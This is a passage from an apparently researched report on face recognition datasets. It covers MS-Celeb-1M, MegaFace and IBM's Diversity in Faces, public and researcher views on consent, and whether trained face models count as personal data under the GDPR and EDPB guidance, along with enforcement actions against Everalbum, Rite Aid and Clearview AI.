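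Other teams turned the photos into new datasets. One team created Racial Faces in the Wild by uploading them to Face++, a commercial service owned by Megvii, to sort them into four racial groups, so Megvii received copies too. The aim was to measure racial bias, but the people in the pictures now had a racial label as well as a name. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists a second fairness dataset, BUPT Faces, built from the same source.

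Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how much researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal in 2019. They found 1,404 papers citing the dataset or something derived from it and read 276 of them. Papers in that sample published in 2020 used the data 54 times, which implies about 270 uses that year if the sample is representative. The true figure is probably higher, because the team could not find every derived dataset and looked only at published research.

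After Microsoft closed the dataset's website, the original pictures were still online in two places. Five derived datasets still contained them, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on them. The closure barely affected most researchers, because they were using derived versions, but it removed the licence that had forbidden anyone to redistribute the data.

Even before that, developers were releasing trained models without the licence's non-commercial restriction. Of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues identified, three kept the restriction and 18 allowed commercial use of their models. The team also collected 14 online discussions about whether a company may use a model trained on non-commercial data. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes it may, because "it would be extremely inconvenient" otherwise. The team acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal.

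Duke University researchers recorded the DukeMTMC videos on campus to develop software for following people between cameras. They withdrew the dataset in 2019, and one of them apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules. Researchers also kept using this dataset after its withdrawal, in at least 135 papers according to the same Princeton team's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*.

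*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier count. The difference may overstate any decline in use, because Peng and colleagues had looked for models trained on the dataset, while the 2023 team searched Google for its name plus "GitHub". That search could easily miss a repository that says "MS1MV3" or gives only the name of a model.

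### What researchers train on in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use MS-Celeb-1M under other names. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) describes a face recogniser for phones, trained on Glint360K, which extends a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and covers 360,232 people. Dai and colleagues used public models trained on Glint360K and on MS1MV3, another cleaned version. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) reports on models trained on WebFace42M, and Öztürk and Marcel trained on the smaller WebFace4M. The WebFace photos were new, but a quarter of the names used to find them came from Microsoft's list.

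Because of that list, people remained in training sets even where developers stopped using Microsoft's pictures. Dai and colleagues matched 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3, the celebrity collection in their test, to people in WebFace42M. They set the threshold so that only about one in 1,000 people absent from WebFace42M would match by chance. They didn't check these matches by eye, and in a similar comparison with another dataset, human reviewers confirmed only about 69% of matches, so the true overlap may be lower. Even so, the overlap is large enough to show that deleting every copy of MS-Celeb-1M would leave most of its people in a newer training set.

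The comparison with the other dataset also shows how hard it is to remove people. To make tests fair, the WebFace team had tried to remove everyone who appeared in any of several test collections, including IJB-C, and took out 10,964 people. Dai and colleagues still found matches for 510 of IJB-C's 3,567 people, 148 of them above the WebFace team's own threshold for removal. After allowing for mistaken matches, they estimated that about one in ten IJB-C people remained. A developer who promised to remove people on request could also miss some if it compared faces in the same way.

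Withdrawal has not stopped the use of VGGFace2 either. Its makers had taken it down by 2021, but Muhammed and colleagues trained on it in 2025 for a paper about giving people control over their face data. Research papers show only what academics use, and companies that sell face recognition seldom have to disclose their training data.

### Flickr photos and ordinary people

Most people in MegaFace were not famous. Yahoo had released a catalogue of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos under Creative Commons licences, which let people share their work on stated conditions. In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington used this catalogue to build a public test for face recognition, and later a training set. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) notes that Google was already training on 200 million photos of eight million people, a collection that nobody outside the company could use.

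Harvey's *MegaFace* reports that the training set came from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users. The set did not contain names, but the record for each face linked to the original photo on Flickr, where a reader could find the account that had posted it. In 2019 *The New York Times* followed such links and found pictures of two children whose mother, in Illinois, had opened a Flickr account in 2005 and forgotten about it, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*.

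The newspaper also obtained the university's download records. Thousands of organisations and individuals had requested the dataset, including Europol, the Turkish police, Google, Huawei and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which runs a face search engine. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020. In April 2026, *FaceLiVTv2* still used training photos from TinyFace, a low-resolution set derived from MegaFace.

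IBM drew on the same Yahoo catalogue for Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million photos released in January 2019 with measurements of each face. The company wanted to help researchers reduce bias, since existing datasets contained too many light-skinned men. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) gives the variety of the photos and their licences as reasons for choosing Flickr. IBM downloaded only photos with a Creative Commons licence, so it could include only people who had chosen to share their pictures freely. The most common tags on a sample of the photos included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends", according to Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces*.

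In March 2019, NBC News told some of the photographers that IBM had used their photos. Its reporter, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses*, described them as "surprised and disconcerted". IBM offered to remove any photo if the photographer sent a link to it. Price (2019) notes in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that IBM did not publish the usernames it had drawn on, so most people had no way of knowing to ask. IBM replied that it gave access only to verified researchers and that individuals could opt out. A class action followed in Illinois.

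### Surveys of researchers and the public

Researchers disagree about consent. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed 480 people working on face recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them in Europe and North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 193 respondents, or 40%, thought researchers should get people's specific informed consent to use their images. Others thought following the image licence was enough. Just under half thought such research should need approval from an ethics board.

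Surveys of the public have mostly asked about being recognised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) reports that 46% of the 4,109 UK adults surveyed thought the public should be able to consent to, or opt out of, the use of face recognition. Support ranged from 70% for use by the police to 7% for use by supermarkets, as *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports. *The landscape of facial processing applications* adds that consent reassured many respondents, and that another survey found support for it among 2,291 Australians. In a study of 6,100 Chinese citizens cited in *Between security and convenience*, 83% wanted more control over their data.

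A US survey dealt more directly with research data. In *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology* (2021), Katsanis, Claes and colleagues asked 2,010 adults to imagine taking part in health research that used pictures of their faces. The question explained that researchers would remove names but someone could sometimes still identify a participant. About 70% were very or somewhat concerned about their privacy if the study used and shared video of their faces, compared with 47% for data derived from face images.

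An embedding is data derived from an image, and the template inversion experiments reconstructed recognisable faces from embeddings. Some respondents who worried less about derived data may have assumed that nobody could do this. The survey did not describe embeddings, so it cannot show whether knowing about them would have changed the answers.

40% of respondents said they would probably or definitely join a study that collected their medical records, DNA and face images, 30% said they would not, and 30% were unsure. People who trusted researchers more were also more comfortable with the use of their face images. Participants in such a study would be asked first and told its purpose, unlike the people in any of the web collections.

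The results therefore show that many people expect a choice, but not how many would refuse if a company asked to train on their holiday photos. Finding that out would take a survey that described the training, who would use the model, and what could be removed afterwards. Even if most people would accept such a use, a person could still have a right to refuse it.

### The argument over consent

Defenders of these datasets first argue that the photos were already public. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) objected to headlines saying that IBM had "scraped" the Flickr pictures, because the people who posted them had licensed them for others to use. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said at the time that "fair use allows all types of content to be used freely". Defenders can also argue that without public datasets, only companies with huge private collections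 could build or test these systems, and outsiders would find it harder to show that the systems work badly for some groups. A third argument is that a trained model contains no photographs, because its backbone is far too small to store them.

Critics reply that someone who publishes a photo for one purpose has not agreed to every other use. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that many of the photographers in IBM's set said they had never imagined their photos being used to train face recognition. Few of the people pictured can have licensed the photos themselves. MegaFace has 672,057 people from 48,383 accounts, about 14 per account, so even if every account holder appears in the data, they make up only about 7% of the people in it. The rest are friends, children, wedding guests and strangers.

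The defenders get less support from the licences than they suggest. Harvey found that 69% of the MegaFace photos had licences barring commercial use and that all the photos required credit to the photographer, which the dataset did not give. Creative Commons later said that anyone distributing licensed works in a dataset must respect such conditions. Besides, a licence concerns the copyright in a picture, and the person in it may still object to having their face measured. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks the state's biometric privacy law does not cover photos but should cover scans made from them.

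The argument that models contain no pictures is weaker for a model that still has its classification head. It also applies to only one kind of objection. The actor may worry that a stranger could recover her face from the model, and evidence about memorisation is relevant to that worry. A journalist in MS-Celeb-1M may object to having helped improve a surveillance company's product, and that objection would hold even if the model had memorised nothing about him.

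Consent normally includes the right to withdraw it later. Muhammed and colleagues argue that this is impossible once a dataset contains someone's pictures, because every organisation that trains on the data keeps its own copy. The history of MS-Celeb-1M supports their argument, since Microsoft could close the dataset's website but could not recall the torrent, the derived datasets or the models in other people's repositories. To offer real withdrawal, a developer would have to keep control of the photos from the start, and retrain the model or stop using it when people withdrew.

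### The search for a real case

No outsider is known to have extracted the face of someone in the training data from a deployed recogniser. Harvey's investigations and Peng and colleagues' study describe the copying of datasets and models, and the reconstructions in the attack research were all done in experiments. Muhammed and colleagues call model inversion a substantial risk but name no incident. Breach reports or court files could still record such a case.

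The lack of cases is weak evidence that models are safe, because an attacker who has copied a model can work on it privately without the developer or the person pictured noticing. But an attacker would have no reason to attack a model for most of the people in these datasets. In 2021, for example, anyone could still download the MS-Celeb-1M photographs, along with an identifier that leads to each person's name.

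## Whether a trained face model counts as personal data

The actor can ask a developer to delete her photographs. In the EU, her rights over the trained model depend on whether its weights are personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information.

### What depends on the answer

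The GDPR already covers training, because the developer collects and copies photographs of people. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, point out that the GDPR gives people no rights over a model between the end of training and a decision to use it. If the weights are personal data, people would have rights during that period too. Someone whose photographs were used in training could ask what the model holds about her, object to its use or demand erasure. The developer would need a legal basis, such as her consent, just to keep the model.

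If a trained face model counts as personal data, people who share it would have duties too. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that uploading, downloading, storing or fine-tuning such a model would each count as processing personal data. On that view, everyone behind the 20 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M needed a legal basis for sharing them.

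Whether a model counts as personal data also affects what happens after unlawful training. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a model still holds personal data, a company that deploys it should check whether the original developer trained it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. A developer that trained on web photos without a legal basis therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous.

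### The arguments on each side

Veale and colleagues conclude that models open to model inversion or membership inference may be personal data. They compare such a model to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names. Pseudonymised data remains personal under the GDPR because somebody with the key can reverse the coding. In their comparison, the model is the coded training data, and other information about the same people is the key.

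Their example for faces was Fredrikson and colleagues' reconstruction attack, which worked on networks trained on images of only 40 people. They were cautious about how well such attacks work in practice, and knew of none outside research.

Nolte and colleagues report that the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark consider large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to contain no personal data. The authorities argue that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights. The Danish authority compared such a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results.

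Nolte and colleagues reply that the format does not matter, since a JPEG file is also unreadable to the eye but is still personal data if it shows somebody. They argue that a language model is personal data if someone can extract personal data from it by reasonable means.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two in *Beyond Disclosure*. They argue that memorisation is itself a form of processing that needs a legal justification, even if nobody extracts anything. In their view, the privacy harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach or moves into a setting where the person did not expect it.

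### What carries over from language models to faces

The evidence that language models contain personal data comes mostly from their output. A user can type a person's name and get facts about that person, sometimes word for word from the training text. A face recognition backbone takes a photo the user already has and returns only an embedding of it.

Nolte and colleagues compare training a model to compressing a file into a ZIP, which keeps the essential details of the larger file. The comparison doesn't fit a face recognition backbone well, because it is too small to store its training photos. It can still hold traces of who was in the training set, which are a weaker kind of personal information.

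The point about format carries over completely. A template is only a list of 512 numbers, yet researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from templates.

The Danish comparison with a statistical report fits the backbone, where each weight reflects many people, but not the classification head. Each column of the head summarises one person's photos, so the head is more like a table with one record per person.

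Some face models are personal data by design. The EDPB holds that a model cannot be anonymous if it was built to provide information about the people whose data trained it, and gives the example of a voice generator tuned to mimic one person. A classifier that a company trains to name its own staff seems to fall into this category, because it names the people in its training data.

### The EDPB's test for AI models

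For other models, the EDPB rejected both a blanket yes and a blanket no, and told national authorities to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data about training people directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to.

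Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, including direct access to the weights. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can access.

The developer must document its case. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also warned that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

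Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as requiring that it be impossible to single out a person, or to link or infer information about them. This is stricter than the standard of the EU's Court of Justice, which accepts a remaining risk if it is insignificant in reality.

### Whose point of view counts

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice took this approach in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal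 data for the SRB when it collected them.

The EDPB built this approach into the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted as a draft in July 2026. Several of its rules bear on face models:

- **Identification does not require a name.** It is enough to distinguish a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.
- **Passing data on can make it personal.** If an organisation is likely to transfer data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for both of them in that transfer.
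- **Suppliers share their customers' position.** If a supplier matches faces on an employer's instructions, the templates are personal data for both.
- **A contract is not a legal prohibition.** A licence that forbids people to attack a model does not make the attack unlikely in the way that an effective law can.
- **A lack of motive counts for little.** Motives are hard to prove and may change.

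The last rule weakens a practical defence of face models, which is that an attacker has little reason to rebuild a celebrity's face from weights when photographs are easy to find online. The EDPB allows authorities to weigh the value of the result against the resources the attack requires, but it does not let a developer assume that nobody will attempt the attack.

### Rules that may still change

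The Guidelines are not final. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and researchers writing in November were still using the consultation version. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that whether information qualifies depends on the organisation holding it. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft from the member states had removed this change by February 2026.

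The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. The data protection authorities had objected that the Commission's wording would narrow the concept of personal data.

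Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when White wrote. According to *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, there were more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy to consider. A separate proposal on the EU's AI Act moved faster and reached provisional agreement in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

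If the governments' position prevails, the definition will stay as it is, and the court's approach in *EDPS v SRB* will continue to guide how authorities apply it.

### A published model with its classification head

Under the draft Guidelines, data that meets three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. No Record Isolation means the data contains no unique combination of values relating to one person. No Linkage means nobody can connect a record to another record about the same person elsewhere. No Inference means nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on the data and could affect that person's rights or interests.

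Neither the EDPB nor the court has applied these criteria to a face recognition model, such as an ArcFace model trained on 100,000 people and published with its classification head.

The head has 100,000 distinct columns, each relating to one person, so the model fails the first criterion. Anyone with a photo of the actor can match it to her column, so the model fails the second. A match also shows that the developer trained on her photos, which no one could conclude from a model trained without her, so the model fails the third.

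The further analysis would probably not help the developer. The columns contain no names, but photos of many people in the training set are easy to find online. The criteria must also hold for all 100,000 people, so a technique that identifies only one of them can be enough to make the model personal data.

### The same model without its head

If the developer publishes only the backbone, no part of the file corresponds to one person. The EDPB accepts that AI models usually contain no records that anyone can directly isolate or link, so the backbone probably meets the first two criteria, but the third is harder to judge.

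| Criterion | Backbone and head | Backbone only |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Not met: one distinct column per person | Probably met |
| No Linkage | Not met: a photo leads to its column | Probably met |
| No Inference | Not met: a match reveals membership | Unclear: depends on how well an outsider can detect membership |

When nobody can trace how an inference works, the EDPB proposes comparing two versions of the data, one produced from the full original dataset and one produced without the person's records. If the inference works only on the first version, it depends on that person's data. For a model, this means training it with and without the person's records, the same comparison that Feldman used to define memorisation.

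The comparison also shows that a model is not personal data about everyone it recognises. The backbone can recognise a phone owner who was never in the training set, which the EDPB treats as generalisation from other people's data. The owner's personal data is in her template and photos, not in the weights.

The comparison gives a small difference for people in the training data, because membership is hard to detect in a model trained on 100,000 people. The EDPB does not require certainty, but the result must be reliable enough for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of the inferred salaries is correct, and the EDPB does not count this as a successful identification.

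Most ordinary people in the training set are in a similar position, since even a positive membership test gives an outsider little reason to think they were in the data.

The actor is more exposed, because a positive test on a celebrity can leave an outsider fairly sure that the celebrity's photos were in the training data. Part of that confidence comes from the model, so one can reasonably argue that the backbone is personal data about her. The developer could reply that most of the confidence comes from knowing that she is famous, and that the test would give a positive result for only a small share of the people in the training data.

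The source of the photos also matters, because if they came from a clinic, knowing that someone was in the training set would reveal that they were a patient. The EDPB gives a similar example of a supposedly anonymous dataset from which someone can work out that a man named Alex belongs to a rowing club. A clinic would also probably have photos of far fewer than 100,000 people, which makes membership much easier to detect.

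Reconstruction adds little to the case against the backbone, because Huang and colleagues' attack without the head recovered very little.

On current evidence, a published model with its head is personal data, and one without its head might be anonymous if it was trained on a large, general collection. The developer would have to show that the risk is insignificant for every person in the training data, including the few whom a membership test might easily identify. Published studies report averages, which cannot show that the risk is insignificant for each person.

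A company that keeps the model and sells only a matching service can argue more strongly that the model is not personal data with respect to its customers, who see only scores or match decisions. In this case, the draft Guidelines leave open whether an assessor should examine the model's weights or its outputs.

### Treating privacy tests as measurements

A developer who wants to show that a backbone is anonymous will probably attack it and report that the attacks failed. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that this result means little unless the developer also shows what the test could have detected. They want developers to validate these tests as laboratories validate their instruments. Makers of diagnostic tests, for example, must state the smallest amount of a substance their test can detect.

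They recommend establishing three properties of a test before relying on it:

- its detection limit, or the smallest leak it can find;
- its bias, or whether it tends to overstate or understate the leak, for instance because the people tested are more typical than those most at risk;
- its uncertainty, which depends on how many people the test covers and how often the developer repeats it.

The detection limit matters a great deal for a model trained on 100,000 people. If a developer runs a test that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 on all of them, it will flag about 100 by chance, give or take about 10. If the model really exposed 15 people, the total would be about 115, which could easily happen by chance.

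Testing a sample of the people in the training data would not settle whether a face model counts as personal data, because the law requires the risk of exposure to be insignificant for each person. If a model were trained on 100,000 people and a perfectly reliable test found nobody exposed among 1,000 chosen at random, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 of the 100,000 were exposed.

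To find a test's detection limit, a developer needs cases where the answer is known. Brännvall and colleagues point to software that validates its measurements by inserting a known leak into the data and checking that the measured risk rises with it. For a face model, a developer could add volunteers' photos to the training set, repeat some of them many times to make memorisation more likely, and find the fewest repetitions the test can detect. That would measure the test's sensitivity to one kind of memorisation, though people with unusual faces might be exposed in other ways.

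A developer cannot take back published weights if someone invents a better attack. Newer attacks have already defeated some defences against model inversion. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing with a stronger attacker than the developer expects, but note that this may not cover a new method.

Differential privacy avoids the problem because its limit holds for any attack. But a large ε guarantees almost nothing, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how small ε must be. The draft Guidelines do not mention differential privacy.

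The team also considers what happens when someone requests erasure after the developer has published a model and deleted the training photos. The developer can no longer compare models trained with and without that person's photos, and its earlier tests, which covered many people at once, reveal little about one individual. A developer that expects such requests could keep the results for each person in the training data, but those results would themselves be personal data.

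These are proposals to the EDPB, not requirements. The team leaves it to lawyers to decide how small a risk to one person must be to count as insignificant.

### When an embedding is biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, which it defines as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary portrait is personal data but not automatically biometric data. Software creates biometric data when it converts the portrait into data that can identify the person.

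A template in an office's access system clearly meets the definition. The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An employer therefore needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of these exceptions.

The columns of a classification head are probably also biometric data, because they come from technical processing of people's faces and each can confirm who someone is when an outsider compares it with a photo. A developer could argue that the stricter rules for sensitive data do not apply, because the purpose of training was to learn general features, not to identify the people in the photos. That argument is hard to make, because training consists of assigning each photo to the right person. The EDPB's Opinion on AI models does not cover those rules, so it does not settle the question.

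The Omnibus negotiations also cover the stricter rules. White reports that the governments' position includes safeguards to allow the use of sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training. An earlier paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU would have limited the exception for AI to "incidental and residual" processing, which would be of little help to developers of face recognition systems because they train on faces deliberately. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes another draft, under which developers who could not erase sensitive data without disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, would instead have to protect the data against further processing.

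Age estimation is a harder case. A website may use software that estimates from a picture of a visitor's face whether they are over 18, then deletes the picture. To make the estimate, the software turns the face into numbers, and two readings of the law lead to different results.

The numbers may be biometric data even if nobody uses them to recognise anyone, because the definition depends on what the data makes possible. The strict prohibition depends on the purpose of the processing, so it would not apply to the website, which is not trying to find out who the visitor is. The website would still need a legal basis for processing personal data.

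Researchers can measure how much identifying information embeddings contain, as George and colleagues did for general image models. The result for an age estimator could depend on how its maker built it. An estimator made by adding an age prediction step to a face recognition backbone would produce embeddings that can identify people, even if the website using it only sees an age.

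## What regulators and courts have ordered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to delete a model because of how the company obtained the photographs, without deciding whether the model's weights are personal data.

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company switched on face recognition for every mobile user outside three US states and the EU, and gave them no way to turn it off. The company also allegedly kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. According to the complaint, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face recognition. It sold the technology under the name Paravision, and JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, lists identity programmes and access control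 among the uses.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order took effect in May 2021. Under the terms in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings of users who had not by then expressly agreed to their creation;
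- within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users.

The FTC's order against the maker of the Ever app counts an ordinary photograph of a face as biometric information. The company therefore had to delete any model developed even partly with Ever users' photographs, including one trained mostly on public pictures, and the FTC didn't have to show that the model had memorised anyone's face. The company also had to delete users' photographs, except those of users with open accounts. For any future product offered in the US, it must get a user's express consent before using their photographs to make an embedding or train a model.

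Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order a course correction. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, he wrote that the agency had previously let companies keep algorithms whose value came largely from "ill-gotten data". The FTC had already ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms in 2019, but Everalbum was the first well-known case about faces.

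### Whether anyone checked the deletion

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material needed as evidence in a lawsuit if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. The FTC could demand records, interview employees and have its staff pose as customers.

The FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report after a privacy group asked, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Outsiders would normally have had to file a freedom of information request to see it. In the report, dated 5 May 2022, the company, by then called Paravision, states that it had sent the FTC all three confirmations on time. The report describes no inspection by anyone outside the company and no test of the models. The company had already told the FTC that the data and algorithms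 were gone before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

Paravision also told the FTC that it had trained none of the technology it was selling on data from the Ever app. It said it now trained only on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the US and the European Economic Area who were contractually required to obtain consent. It did not name the public datasets, but the best-known ones consist largely of photos of people who were never asked for consent. The order may therefore have removed Ever users' photos from the training data while leaving in photos of other people who had not consented.

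The FTC could have tested the claim by comparing the membership scores of former Ever users with those of similar people who had never used the app, though the difference would be small if the company had trained on millions of people.

The order does not require Everalbum to contact its customers, some of whom may have had copies of the old models on their own machines. It binds others only if they act together with the company and know about the order.

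### Later orders against Ring and Rite Aid

In 2023 the FTC settled with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, over employees' access to customers' videos. Ring had to delete videos and face embeddings obtained before 2018, along with any work derived from those videos.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, so the case concerned people in the system's gallery. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) barred the chain from using face recognition in its shops for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos connected with the system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part".

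Unlike Everalbum, Rite Aid had to trace copies held by third parties. It had 60 days to identify everyone who had received the pictures or anything derived from them, tell each recipient to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so Rite Aid did not have to contact a police force that had received a shopper's picture.

The clause on models probably affected Rite Aid less than Everalbum. Rite Aid had bought its system from outside suppliers, and a backbone that a supplier trained on other people's faces is not derived from Rite Aid's pictures. If a supplier had used those pictures for further training, Rite Aid had to tell it to delete the result. In that case the court had to rely on the supplier's word, because the order provides for written confirmation but not for tests of the supplier's models.

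### Clearview AI's gallery

Clearview AI sells what the company calls a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and computes an embedding for each face. A customer submits a picture of an unknown person and gets back matching photographs with links to their source pages. Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI*, a US federal appeals court opinion, that a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said the collection held more than 30 billion photos.

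This gallery harms people more directly than anything a model is known to have memorised. A customer can retrieve real photographs without technical skill or access to model weights, and can identify an ordinary person in the gallery from a snapshot taken on the street. Someone who attacks a backbone trained on 100,000 people gets, at best, a somewhat better guess about whether a person's photos were in the training data.

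If Clearview deleted a woman's photographs and embeddings, its customers could no longer find her, even if its model retained information from them. She could check the deletion by having someone search for her, which is far easier than testing the model's weights for that information.

### European fines and the UK case

Four EU countries have fined Clearview for processing people's faces without a legal basis.

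| Authority | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The penalties against Clearview total €95.7 million, and the company is not known to have paid any of it. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. An authority can't easily collect from a company with no assets in its country. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

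The French and Italian authorities also ordered Clearview to delete data about people in their countries, including photographs and the embeddings made from them. A much narrower order from the Hamburg authority in 2021 had required Clearview to delete the embedding of one man who had complained. It did not cover his photographs, from which the company could have computed a new embedding.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The notice told the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it had. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the notice. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025 (Williams, Church and Butler, *The Information Commissioner's Office v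 Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, 2025), and Clearview appealed.

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. UK law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed points, relying on a summary by the campaign group Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

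- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour;
- if not, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers;
- if so, whether the processing is exempt because those customers are foreign state bodies.

Privacy International argues that Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that Clearview itself does the monitoring, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues having to delete data could end its business. A deletion order limited to one country seems hard to comply with, since a web photo seldom shows where the person lives.

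No judgment seems to have followed by early December. Even if the regulator wins, the lower tribunal must still decide Clearview's appeal against the fine and notice themselves, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*. Canadian courts have moved further. Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*, reports that the Alberta ruling followed similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia the same year.

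### The American settlement

Clearview faced class actions in the US after *The New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020. In a separate case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reached a settlement in 2022 that permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. The company kept the database, and its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

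The class actions covered everyone in the US whose biometric data was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave the class the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company was sold or went public. The stake was worth about $51.75 million in January 2024. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete anything or change how it worked.

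Illinois residents would each have received ten shares of the money, residents of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval. Judge Hamilton reasoned that nobody had represented only the people due one share. All the representatives who agreed to the deal belonged to one of the better-paid groups, and they had replaced eight earlier representatives, none of whom had accepted the deal.

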